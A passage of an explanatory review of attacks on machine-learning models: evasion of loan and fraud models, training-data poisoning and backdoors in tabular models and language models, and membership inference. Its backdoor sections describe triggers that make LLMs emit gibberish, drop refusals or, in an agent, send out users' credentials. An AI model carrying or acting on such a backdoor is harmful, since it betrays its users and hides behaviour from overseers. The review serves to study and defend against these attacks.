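Each extra $1,000 of income lowers the score by 0.03. If the debt ratio stayed at 0.45, she would have to claim an income of about $54,000. But $18,000 is a third of $54,000, not 0.45 of it, so a program that compared the fields would reject the form. If the lender's program instead recalculates the ratio from her stated income, $46,000 is enough. The ratio falls to 0.39, which lowers the score by 0.23, and the extra income lowers it by another 0.18.

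With the consistency rule, the applicant needs to lie by $6,000 instead of $14,000. The same rule can also block an attack. A ratio of 0.35 would be just enough to get her the loan, but if she changed only that field, the program would reset it to 0.45 and refuse her. A rule therefore helps an attacker when changing one field also improves another that the model uses, but it blocks an attacker who can change only the second field.

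She could also claim six years at her address instead of two. Whether this counts as easier than inventing $6,000 of income depends on the measure. Many experiments rescale the fields and measure how far the values move, which ignores how hard each field is to fake. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, interviewed experts on card fraud and scored the difficulty of each change, on a scale where making every change scores 100. Faking a location scores 4, changing the payment amount scores up to 26, and switching to a different stolen card scores 49. They call the values illustrative, but the order seems sensible.

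A real applicant could write $60,000 on the application without working out the smallest lie that would succeed. A smaller lie is better only if the lender is more likely to check a large one.

### Attacks on working systems

BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg, built a model to decide whether a payment may take a customer's account below zero. The model approves safe requests automatically and sends the rest to a member of staff, who can overrule it. Ghamizi and colleagues judged that an attacker could change 16 of the model's 46 features.

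The researchers first tried three existing attacks, which changed the model's answer in 17% to 80% of cases. Every altered request broke at least one of the bank's rules, so the real success rate was zero. They then built an attack modelled on breeding. It makes 40 variants of a refused request and ranks them by whether they obey the rules, how large an overdraft they ask for, how close they are to approval and how little they change. It keeps the better half, mixes and mutates them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The attack found valid, approved versions worth more than 1,000 currency units for 8.45% of 4,000 requests that the model had rightly refused.

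This is unusually good evidence because the model, the data and the rules all belonged to a real bank. But no customer could run the same search through the bank's website, because it could score up to 400,000 variants of each request, received the model's predicted probability every time, and took about 24 days in total. Someone who had stolen a copy of the model could run it at home. The 8.45% success rate may understate the danger from such an attacker, who, given a dozen accounts to choose from, would on average find one that works.

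In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony tested attacks on a loan-approval model, using a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applications. The model correctly refused 82 risky applicants in the test data. At first, the attacks got none of them approved. The standard attack software assumed that a model refuses anyone with a risk above 50%, but this one refused anyone above 19.2%, so the software stopped altering applications too early. After the researchers adapted the attacks, the model approved all 82.

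In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's checking account lowered the predicted risk from 27.5% to 12.7%. The new value is the dataset's code for having no checking account, which is easy to write on a form but also easy for many lenders to verify.

They then attacked a commercial fraud-detection system, which they don't describe for security reasons. They used their own stand-in model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and accepted six of the 44 (13.6%) without human review. With so few trials, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The researchers also assumed that the attacker has the training data, which few outsiders have.

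The 100% and 13.6% figures come from different data, so the difference between them doesn't measure exactly how much less effective an attack is on a live system than in the laboratory. Some drop is still to be expected, because a change just large enough to fool a stand-in model may be too small to fool the real one.

In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) use only the target model's decisions instead of a stand-in. On credit-card approvals, they report success rates of 96% to 100% against eight models within ten rounds of changes. However, a round isn't the same as a query. The attack first ranks the fields by their influence on the model, which normally takes many extra queries or direct access to the model. A lender therefore can't tell from these results how many forms a stranger would have to send.

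Some of the researchers' other tests are odder, such as those on datasets describing weights on a balance and finished games of tic-tac-toe. If the attack moves a weight so that the balance really would tip the other way, the model's new answer is correct, but the researchers still count the attack as a success.

### What to do with impossible applications

By 2024, researchers could build complicated rules into the attack itself. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) allows four types of rule. A field can be fixed, have a lower or upper limit, accept only certain types of value, or depend on other fields. In loan data from the American company Lending Club, for example, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

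Their attack uses full knowledge of the model to push a record towards the wrong answer in small steps. At each step it subtracts a penalty for broken rules and overwrites any field that must equal a formula. If this fails, the attack switches to a slower evolutionary search. They tested it on five neural networks that had correctly refused 66% to 70% of the risky Lending Club loans. Under attack, four of the networks refused less than 8% of them, while the fifth still refused 54%. Models with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered applications can therefore differ greatly in how easy they are to fool.

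In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the handling of the rules affects an attack's success. They used the same lender's loans and kept the neural network, the attack and the permitted size of the changes constant. When they ran the attack without rules and discarded the impossible records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successes remained. When they built the rules into the attack and froze the fields that a borrower can't control, the average was 2,832.3.

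Most of the difference comes from one formula. For a loan with monthly interest rate r and a term of t months,

monthly payment = amount × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month for 36 months has a monthly payment of about $332. If an attack lowers the amount to $9,000 but leaves the payment at $332, the payment no longer matches the loan's terms and the filter removes the record. If the attack also changes the payment to $299, the record is valid and may well get through. This recalculation is easy, so the figure of 3.7 reflects the attack's failure to do it rather than the safety of the model.

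Recalculating the payment alone gave 2,071 successes. Also freezing some fields raised the number, probably because the attack without frozen fields altered others, such as the number of open accounts, and broke rules that it didn't repair. About a quarter of the decisions it changed came from invalid records, whereas every record was valid once those fields were frozen.

Freezing fields had the opposite effect on a dataset of online payments. The main rule there was that a payment must have one card type, not a mixture of Visa and Mastercard. Enforcing this rule during the attack raised the successes from none to 93.7, and freezing the fields outside a payer's control cut them to 4.3. The model's useful information was mostly in fields that the payer couldn't change. The invented lender is more vulnerable because all three of its features depend at least partly on what the applicant writes.

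*TabularBench* (2024), an earlier comparison of models for tables of data, also found that ignoring the rules makes models look more robust than they are and leads to poorer choices of model and defence. In the Luxembourg experiment, ignoring the rules had the opposite effect and made the bank's model look far too weak. The difference comes from how researchers count impossible records. They exaggerate the danger if they count these records as successful attacks, and miss most of it if they discard them and never try an attack that follows the rules.

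Zeng and colleagues count any changed decision, so the total of 2,832.3 may include good applicants whom the attack pushed into refusal, which no borrower would want. They also let the borrower change the loan amount and the term. A person who asks for less money may really be safer to lend to, in which case approval isn't a mistake. Ghamizi and colleagues largely avoided this problem by counting only overdrafts above a minimum size.

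### Lies, changed habits and errors in the model

An applicant who earns $40,000 but writes $46,000 has lied about her income. Her real chance of default hasn't changed, and a lender who checked her payslip would catch the lie.

Suppose instead that she pays off a loan with payments of $4,000 a year. Her debt payments fall to $14,000 and the ratio falls to 0.35, just low enough for the model to approve her. She has told the truth and is probably a better risk than before, which is what the lender would want. But if she borrowed the money from a cousin who expects monthly repayments, she is no safer a borrower, and the new debt won't appear in any credit file.

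Other applicants may exploit an error in the model without lying or changing how they live. For example, a complicated model might have learned from a few coincidences that people who ask for exactly $9,950 always repay. Anyone can ask for that amount, and checking payslips won't reveal the problem, so the lender has to fix the model.

Researchers can't distinguish these cases by experimenting on stored data, because they change the numbers in a row and assume that the borrower would still default. To learn how people change their real behaviour, researchers have to give them a reason to change it.

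Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to score borrowers. They built an app that recorded how participants used their phones and paid them according to the results. In one part, they offered money for changing a particular habit, such as making more calls in a week. Participants found it easier to change outgoing calls and texts than incoming ones, and texts than calls. Complicated measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to change than simple averages.

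The researchers used these results to estimate how much effort each change takes, valued in shillings. If a scoring rule pays b shillings for each unit of some behaviour, and changing the behaviour by d units takes effort worth c × d²/2 shillings, the person gains b × d − c × d²/2. This gain is greatest when d = b/c, so doubling the payment per unit doubles the distortion in behaviour. If an extra daily text earns 10 shillings and c is 2, the person sends five more a day. If c is 10, as it might be for incoming calls, the increase is only one a day.

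Applicants differ in how easily they can change their behavior, so the lender can't correct for the changes by subtracting the same amount from everyone. A high number of texts might come from a high earner, or from someone with a cheap phone plan and free time. The differences occasionally help the lender, when the people who find it easiest to change are also the best borrowers and so become easier to pick out.

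In the main test, the app offered some participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted from their phone use that they were high earners. Others got the same offer for appearing intelligent or having another trait. When participants learned the details of the rule, ordinary prediction rules lost 23% of their performance on average, while a rule that accounted for how hard each behavior was to change lost about 8%. These figures come from the 2020 version of the study, since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

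Nobody in the experiment borrowed anything, and the app predicted people's characteristics rather than whether they would repay. Participants were also explicitly told to act like somebody else. But a loan can be worth far more than $10, so real borrowers may try harder. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which a larger loan limit was one of people's top five reasons for saving money in digital accounts. As an example of plain lying, they cite a census to which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions. In a follow-up survey, people under-reported owning one by 16% to seem poorer.

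### Checking fields against outside records

None of these experiments tested a payslip check directly. The closest test was freezing a field, since an applicant who has to prove her income can't easily change it. The online-payment result suggests that freezing fields can prevent nearly all successful attacks if the model gets most of its information from those fields. The Lending Club result shows that it does little when the model depends on fields the applicant can still change.

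Checking income takes time and money but doesn't make the model less accurate, and the lender doesn't have to check everyone. It could score each approved application again with the stated income cut by 15%, and ask for a payslip only if the model then rejects it. The applicant who claims $46,000 would have to provide one. Somebody with the same debts and address who states $80,000 would not, because the model would also approve her at $68,000. This method would miss applicants who exaggerate their income enough to be approved even after the cut, so the lender should also check a random sample of the other approved applications.

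Suppose 4,500 of the 30,000 approved applicants have to send a payslip and each check costs $10. The checks would cost $45,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if they prevent five defaults. They would also put off some honest applicants, particularly people with irregular work.

### Training on altered applications

In adversarial training, the lender attacks its own model, gives the altered applications their correct labels and adds them to the training data. Ghamizi and colleagues did this with 4,000 altered overdraft requests, then repeated the attack on 4,000 new refused requests. The attack failed every time, though a different one might still work. They suggested running the retrained model next to the original and treating a request as suspicious if only the original approves it.

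Melo and colleagues tested an attack on data from real card payments. Six of the seven authors worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software, and the data covered about 34 million online transactions from a payment processing network. Their attack changes a raw field and then recalculates the fields that depend on it. For example, if spending on a card in the last hour totals $1,200, including a $100 payment, and the fraudster cuts that payment to $50, the total becomes $1,150. The attack needs this step because the model used about 250 calculated features, none of which a fraudster can edit directly.

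Without retraining, the model lost about 30% of its performance under moderate attacks and did no better than guessing under the strongest. Retraining prevented these losses but made the model 4% to 7% worse on ordinary payments. If retraining gains 30% on altered frauds and loses 4% to 7% on the others, it improves performance overall only if more than about 12% to 19% of frauds are altered in this way.

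Simonetto and colleagues' results for loans vary widely between models. The table gives the percentage of risky Lending Club loans that each network correctly rejected.

| Network | Normal training, no attack | Normal training, attacked | Retrained, no attack | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
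| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Retraining protected the first two networks but badly harmed the last two, TabNet and STG. After retraining, TabNet approved every risky loan, even with no attack. STG had been the hardest to fool, but retraining made it far worse than the attack had. A lender therefore has to test the retrained version of its own model and can't rely on results from another lender's model.

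The table covers only risky loans, so it also doesn't show whether a network refuses good customers. A network that refused more applicants of every kind would score better here. TabTransformer's rise from 69.5% to 73.9% might be a real improvement or might partly reflect more refusals overall.

Zeng and colleagues used a measure that takes both groups into account by rating how well a model ranks risky loans above safe ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.2 on this data. Their undefended network fell from 0.31 to 0.11 under attack, which is worse than random. After retraining, it scored 0.32 under the same attack. Combining several models, a commonly suggested defence, gave only 0.11.

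### Limits on what a field can do

The 20-year cap on time at an address limits how much that field can affect the decision. Zeng and colleagues tested a more general cap, which pulled extreme values in any field back to within three standard deviations of the average. It made no difference on the Lending Club loans and made the results somewhat worse on the other datasets. The attack changed numerical fields by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so it rarely produced an extreme value. If incomes have a standard deviation of $60,000, the attack could change an income by $6,000, which is exactly how much the applicant needs to misstate it.

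A tighter limit would work better but would also shut out some honest applicants. The lender could count only the first $40,000 of any unproven income. It would then refuse our applicant whatever income she claimed. It would also refuse an honest person with the same debts and address who earned $46,000, until she sent a payslip.

The Kenyan method is a gentler limit because it gives less weight to behaviour that is easy to change. It sacrifices some accuracy when nobody manipulates their behaviour, but loses less when people do. To use it, the lender would first have to find out how hard each change is for its own applicants, and an experiment with 1,557 people would be a lot of work for a lender with two data scientists.

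### Watching for repeated applications

Melo and colleagues mention that a real attacker can send only a limited number of queries before somebody notices and blocks them, but they didn't test the effect of such a limit. It would stop some of the attacks. The breeding search on the bank's model could need hundreds of thousands of answers for a single request, which would be impractical against a lender that allows three applications a month.

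Cartella and colleagues avoided the need for many tries by doing all their searching on a stand-in model and submitting each altered transaction once. A loan applicant who lies about her income may not need many tries either. If she adds $1,000 to her stated income each time, she gets the loan on her sixth altered form, and if she claims $60,000 on her first altered form, she gets it immediately.

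The lender can catch the slower method by comparing each form with the same person's earlier ones. If the stated income rises from $40,000 to $46,000 in a week, the lender should ask for proof rather than refuse the application automatically, because some people will have corrected a typing error or found a better job. Several people working together could still avoid this check by each testing a different version of the form.

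### From a success rate to a loss

A laboratory success rate measures how often an attack works once somebody tries it. An actual lender's losses can depend much more on how many applicants try and how many of them other checks catch. Suppose 5% of the 20,000 applicants whom the lender refuses each year would lie about their income, and each has a 14% chance of default. If the lie works 95% of the time, the lender makes 950 extra loans, of which about 133 default. At up to $10,000 per default, it loses up to $1.33 million. If payslip checks catch nine in ten liars, that maximum falls to about $133,000. Without those checks, raising the success rate from 95% to 100% would add only $70,000 to the $1.33 million.

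None of the experiments measured either the 5% or the nine in ten. The lender could estimate the 5% by checking the incomes of a random 1% of the people it approves. In this example that is about 310 people a year, of whom nine or ten would have lied. The sample has to come from the approvals, because a successful evasion attack never reaches the staff who review refusals.

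## Experiments on planting records in training data

Poisoning a lender's training data with planted records changes the model, so later applicants can answer truthfully and still get loans the lender should refuse. Lying on an application may also lead the model to a wrong decision, but it leaves the model unchanged.

The attacker moves first by choosing records to plant, and the owner then trains on them without knowing it. If D is the genuine data, P the planted records and θ the model's parameters, the attacker wants to

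choose P to maximise gain(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises error(D + P, θ).

The second half of that line is ordinary training, but choosing the planted records P in the first half is hard, because the attacker would have to train a new model to see the effect of each choice. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) developed a method for linear regression and tested it on loan-assessment data, among other kinds. In some later experiments, researchers planted records of one obvious type instead of searching for the best P.

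An attacker can change the label on an existing record, which requires permission to edit the table, or add a new record, which may only require permission to submit one. Some attackers try to make the model wrong as often as possible, which the owner will probably notice. Others try to get one small group of applicants approved without changing any other decisions. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, which affects only applications that contain a trigger.

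### Three hundred planted loans

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a decision tree, which sorts applicants into groups and uses each group's past default rate as its prediction. One group has incomes below $25,000, debt payments above 60% of income and less than a year at the current address. Only 100 of the 200,000 past loans went to this group, all before the lender used a model, and 40 of them defaulted. The tree predicts a 40% chance of default, so the lender refuses everyone in the group.

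An attacker now adds n loans with the same features and the label "repaid". The group's default rate becomes 40/(100 + n), which is below the 10% cutoff once n is more than 300. For a group with g genuine loans and d defaults, the attacker needs

n > 10d − g.

This formula doesn't include the total of 200,000, so a lender with two million past loans but the same 100 loans in this group would be no safer. Switching labels takes far fewer records than planting new ones, since changing 31 of the 40 defaults to "repaid" lowers the default rate to 9%.

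The planted loans would barely change the model's accuracy. If the lender tests the model on 20,000 past loans, about ten belong to this group, so the planted loans would change about ten decisions, or 0.05%.

Monthly retraining gives the attacker repeated chances. An insider could add 25 loans a month for a year, and an accomplice could apply after each retraining to see whether the group now gets approved. The planted rows stay in the table, so every new model learns from them until somebody removes them. But each accomplice who defaults also adds a genuine default to the group's training data, and the attacker needs nine more planted loans to cancel it. Defaults take months to appear, so the accomplices could all borrow before the first one enters the data.

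This attack would be very difficult for an outsider because the lender refuses everyone in the group, so it gets no new labeled loans from them. An outsider could choose a group just inside the cutoff instead, but would have to borrow and repay $10,000 hundreds of times. An insider, or a company that sells the lender records of past loans, could add the rows without making any loans.

### Experiments on tables of data

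A single planted row changes decisions much more easily in some types of model than in others. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) used 30 public datasets, including one on card fraud, and added an exact copy of one case, with the wrong label, to training data of at most 2,400 rows. The copy reversed 98.7% of correct predictions by a random forest, 52% by CatBoost, which is also built from trees, and 1.8% by logistic regression. The same copy with the right label reversed none.

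A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a random sample that includes any given row about 63% of the time. A tree trained on the planted copy will probably repeat its label, so a majority of the trees give the wrong answer. If the lender used such a forest, the applicant with a 14% predicted chance of default would need only one planted copy. The 37% of trees trained without it would still predict 14% on average and the others 0%, for an overall prediction of about 5%.

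Logistic regression was more resistant but predicted less well than the best models on these datasets, averaging 0.885 against about 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best models were tabular foundation models, which read the labelled rows when they make a prediction instead of training on them beforehand. One wrong copy reversed 53% of the correct predictions of one such model and 65% of another's, and three copies reversed almost all. An attacker could delete the copy straight after the decision, so the owner would have to log which rows the model read for each prediction.

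In these tests the attacker knew every detail of the application in advance and planted a row for that one case. A backdoor takes more rows but works for any input that carries the trigger. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes triggers that shift a record's fields by set amounts but keep each field within its normal range, so a limit like the lender's 20-year cap wouldn't stop them. When 1% of the training rows carried the trigger and a false label, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in most tests, and accuracy on ordinary rows hardly changed. At the lender, 1% would be 2,000 rows.

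Some of the card-fraud results are weaker evidence of a backdoor than they appear. One trigger made the models classify about 99.9% of payments as legitimate, but 99.8% of the payments in that dataset are legitimate anyway, and the measure of success doesn't seem to exclude them. The opposite trigger, which makes payments look fraudulent, also worked about 99.9% of the time. That is much stronger evidence of a backdoor, though this trigger wouldn't help a thief get fraudulent payments approved.

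A loan applicant would also have to produce the trigger, which she can't do if it changes the debt figure from the credit bureau.

### The study of 250 documents

Outsiders have a better chance of planting records in the training data of large language models, which learn from huge amounts of public text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported the largest experiment on this until then, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

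The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, as is usual, at about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained a passage of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

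The attack did not work with 100 planted documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest.

Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to make the model unlearn the response. Likewise, only genuine loans from the rare group of borrowers counteract the planted ones.

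The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was nearly harmless and gave a thief no obvious way to profit. Anthropic said the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They also planted a trigger during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, which made a model answer harmful requests it otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

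The study didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant. In a side experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

### Replications and limits from 2026

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but their attack needed a higher number. In 161 fine-tuning runs, they taught an AI agent to send out its user's credentials once the date reached 2026. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. But when the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them easier to catch.

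*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models poisoned in the first stage of training would still run an attacker's command as finished agents, after clean later stages. The 2025 study had not tested this. With 0.1% of the first-stage text poisoned, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, closer to the one used in 2025, the figure was only 10.5%.

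In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the well-known figure of 250, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. The 0.1% figure corresponds to roughly half a million documents. So 250 documents are enough to make a raw model produce gibberish, but probably far too few to make a finished agent reliably take a harmful action. However, the attack got stronger as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and nobody has published a test on a model as large as those leading companies sell.

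### The cost of poisoning web data

An attacker also has to get the poisoned documents into the training data. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle, rather than the number of documents.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that some of the domain names on these lists have expired, so anyone can buy them and serve different images. In the best-known estimate of the cost, a buyer could control 0.01% of a list of 400 million images, or about 40,000, for $60 a year. In a test on the researchers' own copy, swapping 1,000 images made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Those images had to match particular captions, and buying their domains would have cost up to $1,000.

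That price is for a single loophole as it stood in 2023. Six of the ten datasets later adopted a check that closes it, but three newer datasets came out without the check.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines web page comments as another way to plant text in training data. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor text. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, so a poisoner would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. The researchers used stored pages and posted nothing on live sites, where spam controls might block many attempts.

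Poisoning with gibberish would also work less well than planting a false claim, because some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' test, this rewriting removed the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted claims. The researchers trained models on data that included text favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, their largest model preferred the promoted brand 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a model trained on clean text. Further training as an assistant shrank the gap to less than three percentage points.

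### Who has the access

| Experiment | What the attacker needs | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Alparslan | Permission to edit labelled rows, and the applicant's exact details | Data staff, or an intruder with their password, working with the applicant |
| Tajalli and colleagues | The whole training set, and control of later inputs | Data staff or a data supplier, working with the applicant |
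| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents in the training text | Anyone whose pages pass the developer's filters |
| Carlini and colleagues | Expired domains on a dataset's list | Anyone with a small budget |
| Graf and colleagues | Comments on at least 100,000 pages | Somebody who runs automated accounts |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.1% of the training text, for a strong effect | Very few outsiders |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Control of the whole training process | The model's publisher |

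The attacks that strangers could carry out are on models trained on public data. A lender's loan table is private, so the people who could poison it are mainly insiders, suppliers and intruders. Most of them could simply change an accomplice's record instead. Poisoning might still appeal to an insider who is about to leave, because the planted rows would keep affecting the model after the company closed the account used to add them.

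### Defences at training time

Records of where data came from are probably the lender's best protection. Every real loan has a payout recorded in the accounts, so 300 planted loans would be missing $3 million in payouts. A program can drop any row without a matching payout before each retraining. For loan records bought from another company, the lender would have to ask the seller for proof. Web datasets can store a hash of each image, which exposes later swaps but not an image that was already bad when it was hashed.

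Removing examples that lower accuracy works much less well against a targeted attack. The lender would train one model with a new batch of records and one without, and reject the batch if it lowered accuracy on trusted loans. This should catch general degradation, but the 300 planted loans would raise accuracy very slightly. Of the ten test loans in the rare group, six were repaid and four defaulted, so a model that approves all ten is right more often than one that refuses them all. The lender should measure profit and loss instead. If each good loan earns $400 and each default loses up to $10,000, approving all ten could lose $37,600. Neither measure would reveal a backdoor, because the trusted loans don't contain the trigger.

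Unusual errors are more informative. The lender can score each new row with the model that was in use when the loan was supposedly made. The planted loans would stand out because that model would have refused all of them. An insider could backdate them to before the lender used a model, but then comparing the data with last month's copy would show new rows with old dates.

The lender could also look for groups whose results suddenly improve. If 40% of a group normally default, the chance that 25 new loans in a row are repaid is about 1 in 350,000. This search is easy with three features. The Luxembourg bank's overdraft model has 46 features, which form 15,180 sets of three, so staff would have to deal with more false alarms.

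Holding back new data gives staff time to find planted records. Wikipedia's volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, so Carlini and colleagues recommended a delay before an edit enters the copies that developers train on. A lender that waited six months would also see some of the accomplices' loans default before it trained on them, but its model would be slower to reflect a recession. The delay would do more harm to a card company, since fraud methods change quickly.

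Published software for detecting poisoning is a weaker safeguard. Tajalli and colleagues tried four such defences, and their backdoor got past each one in most cases. Combining several defences may not help either. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35 defences against various attacks on machine learning, brought 11 into a common test system, and found that some made others work worse.

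### Criminal use

There is no public case of a criminal making money by poisoning training data. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison two image datasets. The only site that fit the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements on it. The search covered only this method, and its data are now more than four years old.

The lack of loan fraud cases probably reflects a real lack of attacks. Someone who poisons the training data has to wait for the next retraining and hope the planted records work, whereas a false payslip or an edited credit file brings the money sooner. The defaults would also eventually show up in the lender's accounts, even if nobody worked out the cause.

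The lack of cases is much weaker evidence that paid promotion isn't happening. A company that planted thousands of comments praising its own products would look like any other spammer, and nobody would report a loss from a model that slightly favoured those products.

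## Experiments on recovering data and models through queries

Someone without access to a model's training data may still learn about it by querying the model. The answers can show whether a particular person's record was in the data, and some models repeat parts of their training text. With enough answers, an outsider can also build a copy of the model.

### Why answers reveal training data

Training reduces a model's errors on past examples, so its predictions tend to be more confident for those examples than for new ones. The effect is strong in a random forest, where each tree trains on about 63% of the records. Suppose the lender used a forest whose trees repeat the label of any loan they trained on. A man borrowed from the lender five years ago and defaulted, as 14% of similar borrowers do. Someone who enters his old details gets a predicted default risk of about 68%, because the 63%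 of trees that trained on his loan predict default with certainty and the others predict 14% on average. The prediction would be about 5% if he had repaid and about 14% if he had never borrowed, so it reveals both that he borrowed and that he defaulted.

The lender's real formula would reveal almost nothing about the borrower, because one loan among 200,000 barely changes its four parameters. An attacker would also need to know the borrower's income, debts and years at his address when he applied, so a former spouse is a more likely attacker than a stranger.

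For some models, finding out that a person's record was in the training data is enough to reveal something private about them. If a lender built a model to predict how much money it will recover from defaulted loans, everyone in the training data would be a defaulter.

### Membership inference as a statistical test

A real model's answers are less clear-cut, because its predictions for people outside the training data vary too. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, treated the problem as a choice between two explanations. The attacker trains many models on similar data, half of them with the target's record and half without. Each model gives a score s for the record, such as its confidence in the correct label. The attacker then calculates

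Λ = p_in(s) / p_out(s),

where s is now the real model's score, p_in(s) is how likely that score is from a model trained with the record, and p_out(s) is how likely it is from one trained without it.

Suppose the scores average 2 when the model was trained on the record and 0 when it was not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A score of 3 from the real model is then about 55 times as likely with the record as without it. An attacker who accepts one false alarm per 1,000 non-members needs a score above 3.09, and finds about 14% of members.

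The false-alarm rate matters because most people are not in the data. Suppose an attacker has details of 10 million adults, of whom 200,000 once borrowed from the lender. A test that classifies 60% of each group correctly would flag 120,000 borrowers and 3.92 million others, so only 3% of the people flagged would be borrowers. A second test that flags 1% of borrowers and 0.01% of everyone else would flag 2,000 borrowers and 980 others, so about two-thirds of the people flagged would be borrowers. On an equal mix of borrowers and others, the second test's accuracy would be only 50.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

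Carlini and colleagues found this problem in a simple attack on an image-recognition model. The attack guessed that images on which the model had low error were in its training data, and it was right 60% of the time. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it identified no training images. Their likelihood-ratio test found about ten times as many training images as earlier attacks did at low false-alarm rates. Researchers have been slow to stop relying on average measures, and *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) still argued against the practice.

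### Membership tests on language models

One of those average measures is the AUC, the chance that a test scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the likelihood-ratio test on a far larger scale than anyone before, training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When a model saw each text once, which is common in large training runs, and the amount of text suited its size, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Models leaked more when texts were repeated, and for one model the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

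Hayes and colleagues also took the 1,000 texts that the test most strongly identified as training data for one model. Of these, 713 were training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing, so even the test's most confident identifications were wrong 29% of the time. The attack used 128 comparison models, which almost nobody could afford to train for a large commercial model. They see their results as an upper limit on what attacks using less computation could achieve in the same setting.

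Other researchers had reported better results with attacks that needed less computation, but many of their test sets were flawed. In WikiMIA, a popular test set, the members came from Wikipedia pages written before 2017 and the non-members from pages written after the start of 2023. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that a program could tell the two groups apart by their words alone. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it found 94.7% of members without using a language model, while the best published attack found 43.2%. Similar programs beat the attacks on seven other test sets, though sometimes by less than one percentage point.

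This criticism makes the earlier successes poor evidence of leakage, but it doesn't show that models leak nothing. The best way to answer it is to test attacks on members and non-members that can't be told apart by their wording. Hayes and colleagues did this by dividing their texts at random. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, matched the two groups by vocabulary and, where they could, by date and quality, after which a word-counting program did no better than guessing. The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68 on models with up to 32 billion parameters. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless attack look excellent. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also found that common attacks did less well on clean test sets. Language models seem to leak membership, but too weakly for an attacker to be confident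 about most texts.

### Memorised text

Language models can also reproduce training text word for word. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) lists rare or duplicated text, larger models and longer prompts among the factors that make this more likely. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the extractable share of *The Great Gatsby* rose from 1.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model to 20.9% for the largest.

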